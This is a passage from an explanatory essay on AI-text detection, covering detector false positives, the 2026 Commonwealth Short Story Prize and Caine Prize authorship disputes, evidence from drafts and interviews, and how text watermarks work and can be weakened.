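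Detector scores can also mislead teachers. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might mean a probability, the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a percentile in some reference collection. Even a probability depends on how common machine-written essays were in the collection the developers used to set the scale.

A detector's percentage may be a probability or a share of the text, and the difference matters when a publisher acts on it. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) describes the novel *Shy Girl*, which Pangram scored as 78% AI. Its author denied using AI and said a hired editor might have introduced it. Hachette cancelled the American edition and pulped the British copies. On either reading, the score can't show who used AI.

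### Writers who resemble an assistant

A detector's low average false-positive rate can hide a very high rate for a few people. Suppose one student in a thousand writes so much like an assistant that a detector flags half of that student's essays, and it never flags anyone else's. The average false-positive rate is 0.05%, but that student can expect ten flags in a course with 20 essays. After the first few, the teacher will probably feel surer of the accusation, although every flag has the same innocent cause, the student's writing style.

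A second detector may not help this student much, because detectors can share the same weakness. If two detectors each had a 1% false-positive rate and made their mistakes independently, both would flag only one human essay in 10,000. With independent mistakes, the seven detectors Liang tested would all have flagged at most about three of the 91 essays, since 0.613 to the seventh power is about 0.03. All seven actually flagged 18. The mistakes clustered on particular essays, presumably the most predictable ones.

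The Maryland student's mother suggested that teachers should first get to know a student's level of skill. This is good statistical advice because it addresses Garland's objection that a marker usually doesn't know how the individual student writes. A few essays written in class would provide a comparison, but they would have to be similar in kind to the disputed essay, because most people write differently in an exam and at home.

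Some students have started to write worse on purpose so that their work isn't mistaken for AI. In Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), a Trinidadian secondary school student describes an AI checker that assignments must pass. She says a perfect paper scores as AI, so she adds errors and then loses marks for them. Routledge's students also added errors, but to hide a machine's work, so a marker who treats small mistakes as signs of a person can't tell the two kinds of work apart.

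### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize in May 2026 with "The Serpent in the Grove". The British literary magazine Granta published the story online. On 18 May, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about AI, posted on Bluesky that it looked like a "100% AI generated story". Others soon made the same accusation on Reddit and X.

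The accusers had a result from Pangram and a list of stylistic habits. The story often described things by what they were not, and it used about 28 dashes in 3,385 words, or one every 120 words. People wrote this way before language models existed. The dash count is evidence only when compared with counts from similar stories by people, and few critics seem to have made that comparison. Others attacked the similes, but bad similes don't show that a machine wrote the story. New Statesman (2026) added that Nazir's portrait looked AI-generated, but someone can retouch a photograph with AI and still write their own fiction.

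In posts quoted by Global Voices, James O'Sullivan recognised several habits of current models in the story, including aphorisms that sound profound but mean little. He still thought Nazir might have written it. He warned that such accusations would most harm writers whose style overlaps with a model's for reasons unrelated to AI.

One reason human writers are mistaken for machines is that both can learn from the same writing. The critic Lina Abushouk argued that the conventions of prizewinning postcolonial fiction are now so fixed that a model can reproduce them convincingly. A person could learn the same conventions from the same stories, and would then resemble the model without either having copied the other. The resemblance would grow as models got better at the genre.

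#### Granta asks Claude

Granta had no part in choosing the winners. Its publisher, Rausing (2026), disclosed that the magazine had shown the story to Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but added that a morning greeting and a paragraph about farming didn't fit the pattern. Claude said that if the story had a human core, it was probably in those passages, and AI had elaborated around it.

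Many people mocked Granta for this. In November, Desai and colleagues defended the magazine as "not naive, but just a few months early", because the newest models had by then matched specialised detectors. Their tests show that asking a model is no longer a foolish method, but they can't confirm Claude's earlier answer about one story. Claude had described that story as a person's ideas in partly machine-written prose, a combination that the best models still misjudged about a fifth of the time.

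Claude's agreement with Pangram is also weaker evidence than two independent results would be, since both may respond to the same features of the prose. Rausing allowed that the AI-generated criticism might itself reflect "AI bias", and wrote that nobody might ever know the truth.

#### How the organisers cleared the winners

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, declined to use an AI detector. Its director-general, Farook (2026), explained on 19 May in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that giving unpublished entries to an AI checker would raise problems of consent and ownership. All the shortlisted writers had declared that they used no AI. The Foundation would work on a "principle of trust" until there was a reliable tool that also dealt with these problems.

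The objection about consent is reasonable for thousands of unpublished entries but much weaker for "The Serpent in the Grove", which anyone could read on Granta's website and which several people had already put through Pangram.

The Foundation then spent a month reviewing all the regional winners. On 22 June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation's staff had discussed the creative process with each winner, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. The staff were satisfied that AI had not written any of the winning stories. Farook accepted that detectors could be useful indicators but said they were not conclusive evidence on their own.

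Nazir won the overall prize from 7,806 entries. He said the story came from memories of his childhood in rural Trinidad. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), he wrote six or seven drafts, often dictating into his phone and refining each line before moving on, because the screen showed only a few lines at a time. He had earlier said that chronic health conditions prevented him from typing at a desk for long.

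Nazir also said in his defense that AI detectors are completely unreliable on highly polished human prose. That is true of some detectors, but not of Pangram in published tests. The Atlantic asked Jenna Russell, a researcher at Pangram and one of Desai's co-authors, to run the prize's winning stories from the past 15 years through Pangram. An excerpt from the article in Longreads (2026) reports that it flagged almost none of them. The exceptions included three stories from 2026, Nazir's among them, and one from 2025.

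This pattern is evidence against the idea that Pangram mistakes fiction from the Caribbean, Africa or Asia for machine writing, because earlier winners came from the same regions. It is also hard to explain by chance. Five regional winners a year for 15 years makes about 75 stories, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would be expected to make even one false flag in fewer than one in a hundred collections of that size. Either Pangram makes many more mistakes on some kinds of recent fiction than on the texts in those tests, or some of the stories contained machine-written prose.

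The Foundation based its conclusion on evidence that Pangram didn't have. But Farook's announcement describes the drafts only in general terms, so readers can't weigh them against the detector's result. In July, a critic in UnHerd (2026) still thought AI had most likely generated at least three of the stories. Granta ended its partnership with the prize. The next competition is delayed until January 2027 while the organisers review the rules, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) page.

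### The Caine Prize and the choice of whom to check

In October 2026 Simbarashe Kundizeza, from Zimbabwe, faced a similar accusation after winning the Caine Prize for African Writing for the story "The Blue Fighter". The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged the entire story except for an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI.

Over about a month, the prize's investigators interviewed Kundizeza and examined his drafts and their timestamps. They established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours in total. The organisers let the award stand and will require declarations about AI from shortlisted writers and the publishers who submit their work (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

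By contrast, the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, a French literary award, dropped a Haitian-Canadian writer's novel from their longlist in September after looking into similar claims, though he too denied using AI.

The Atlantic defended its article on Kundizeza by pointing out that Pangram had rated the work of all 25 previous Caine winners as fully human. That makes it less likely that Pangram is generally biased against African writers' English. But with only 25 stories, the result is consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 11%, and it can't rule out that Pangram misjudges one writer's style.

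All the authors NPR discusses are nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, called the accusations racist. People can use a detector unfairly even if its error rate is the same for everyone. If suspicious readers check 1,000 stories by one group of writers and 100 by another, the first group will face about ten times as many false accusations. Testing Pangram on old winners can't show whether this is happening, because we would need to know which other authors the accusers checked and why.

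### Whether people are adopting assistants' wording

People may also be starting to write more like assistants. The New Statesman cites a 2024 paper from the Max Planck Society on the spread in speech of words that assistants use often. Speech is better evidence than new essays, where a rise in these words could just mean that more people were using chatbots to write. Even so, a speaker may be reading from a script that a chatbot helped to write.

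This kind of drift would weaken the evidence from style even if models stopped changing. In the earlier example of reward training, the model used a style 60 times as often as people, who used it in 1% of their answers. If people started using it in 5% of their answers, the ratio would fall to 12, and a detector that relied on the style would wrongly flag five times as many of their answers.

Researchers could look for such a drift by collecting supervised, handwritten essays every year and running the same detector on all of them. A rising share of flagged essays would be evidence that human writing had changed.

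Some people come under suspicion for habits they already had. The futurist Amy Webb said on a podcast that she naturally speaks and writes in run-on sentences and now has to convince people that this is just how she writes.

### Drafts, edit histories and chat logs

Drafts and edit histories can show whether an author spent a month on a text or pasted it in a second, which the finished text can't show. A convincing history contains false starts, passages the author later cut, and changes spread over several days. A record of twenty-seven hours of work on a short story is hard to reconcile with simple pasting.

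A detailed revision history makes honest authorship more likely, because faking a convincing one takes much more trouble than pasting. It isn't proof, since someone could copy a chatbot's story by hand in stages, or ask the chatbot for a rough draft and several revisions. A history that an online editor recorded automatically is stronger evidence than a folder of files on the author's own computer, whose dates the author can change.

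A missing draft history is weak evidence that a machine wrote the text, because many people overwrite the same file or throw away their notes. A writer who dictates may also produce whole paragraphs at once, which a teacher looking through the edits could mistake for pasting. Knowing about Nazir's phone and health would change how an investigator interpreted such a record.

A chatbot company's logs could provide more direct evidence. A record of someone asking for a story and receiving the same text they later submitted would leave little doubt that a model wrote it. But finding no such record at one company doesn't rule out that the writer used another company's assistant or a model on their own computer. Most teachers and prize judges also have no access to these logs, for good privacy reasons.

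### Questioning the writer

Both prizes interviewed their winners. A writer can explain why a scene is there or what an earlier version contained, and an investigator can compare the answers with the drafts. Someone who had only pasted in generated text would have to invent these details on the spot and keep them consistent with the drafts.

Jarrel de Matas, who teaches in a department of bioethics and health humanities in Texas, told Global Voices that some medical residents presented their case reports less well than the written versions suggested. The gap may be a sign of outside help, but people who write well often speak less well, particularly in a second language.

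### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company adds to a model's text as the model writes. It can work even if the model matches human writing perfectly. The limit on detection applies to people who have only the words, and checking for a watermark also requires a secret key.

In the earlier example, a perfect base model continues "so long and thanks for" with "all" half the time, and with "the" and "your" a quarter of the time each. To choose a word, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "all" if the number is below 0.5, "the" if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and "your" if it is higher. A watermarking program instead calculates the number from the secret key and the preceding words. Across many different passages, the three words still appear in the same proportions, so a reader without the key notices no difference.

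Someone with the key can recalculate each number and check whether the text contains the word the program would have chosen. The model's text matches every time. A person's choice matches by chance with a probability of ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ¼ × ¼, or 37.5%. The probability that a person matches 20 separate choices like this one is about three in a billion. Checking this simple version also requires the model's probabilities at each step, but other designs need only the key and the text.

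The false-positive rate doesn't depend on the writer's style, because the secret numbers are unrelated to how anyone writes. A non-native speaker, or a novelist who happens to write like ChatGPT, is no more likely to match them than anyone else, a protection that no style-based detector can offer.

But a watermark identifies only text from models that add one, so text without one may still come from another model. A person can weaken the mark by rewriting sentences, and a second language model can remove it by paraphrasing the whole text. Short or predictable answers, such as the product of 347 and 28, are hard to mark because the model has few or no alternatives to choose from.

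Even a clear watermark doesn't show who came up with the ideas or whether anyone broke a rule. If a student asks an assistant to correct the grammar of an essay and the assistant writes out the whole text again, the mark may appear in sentences the student wrote.
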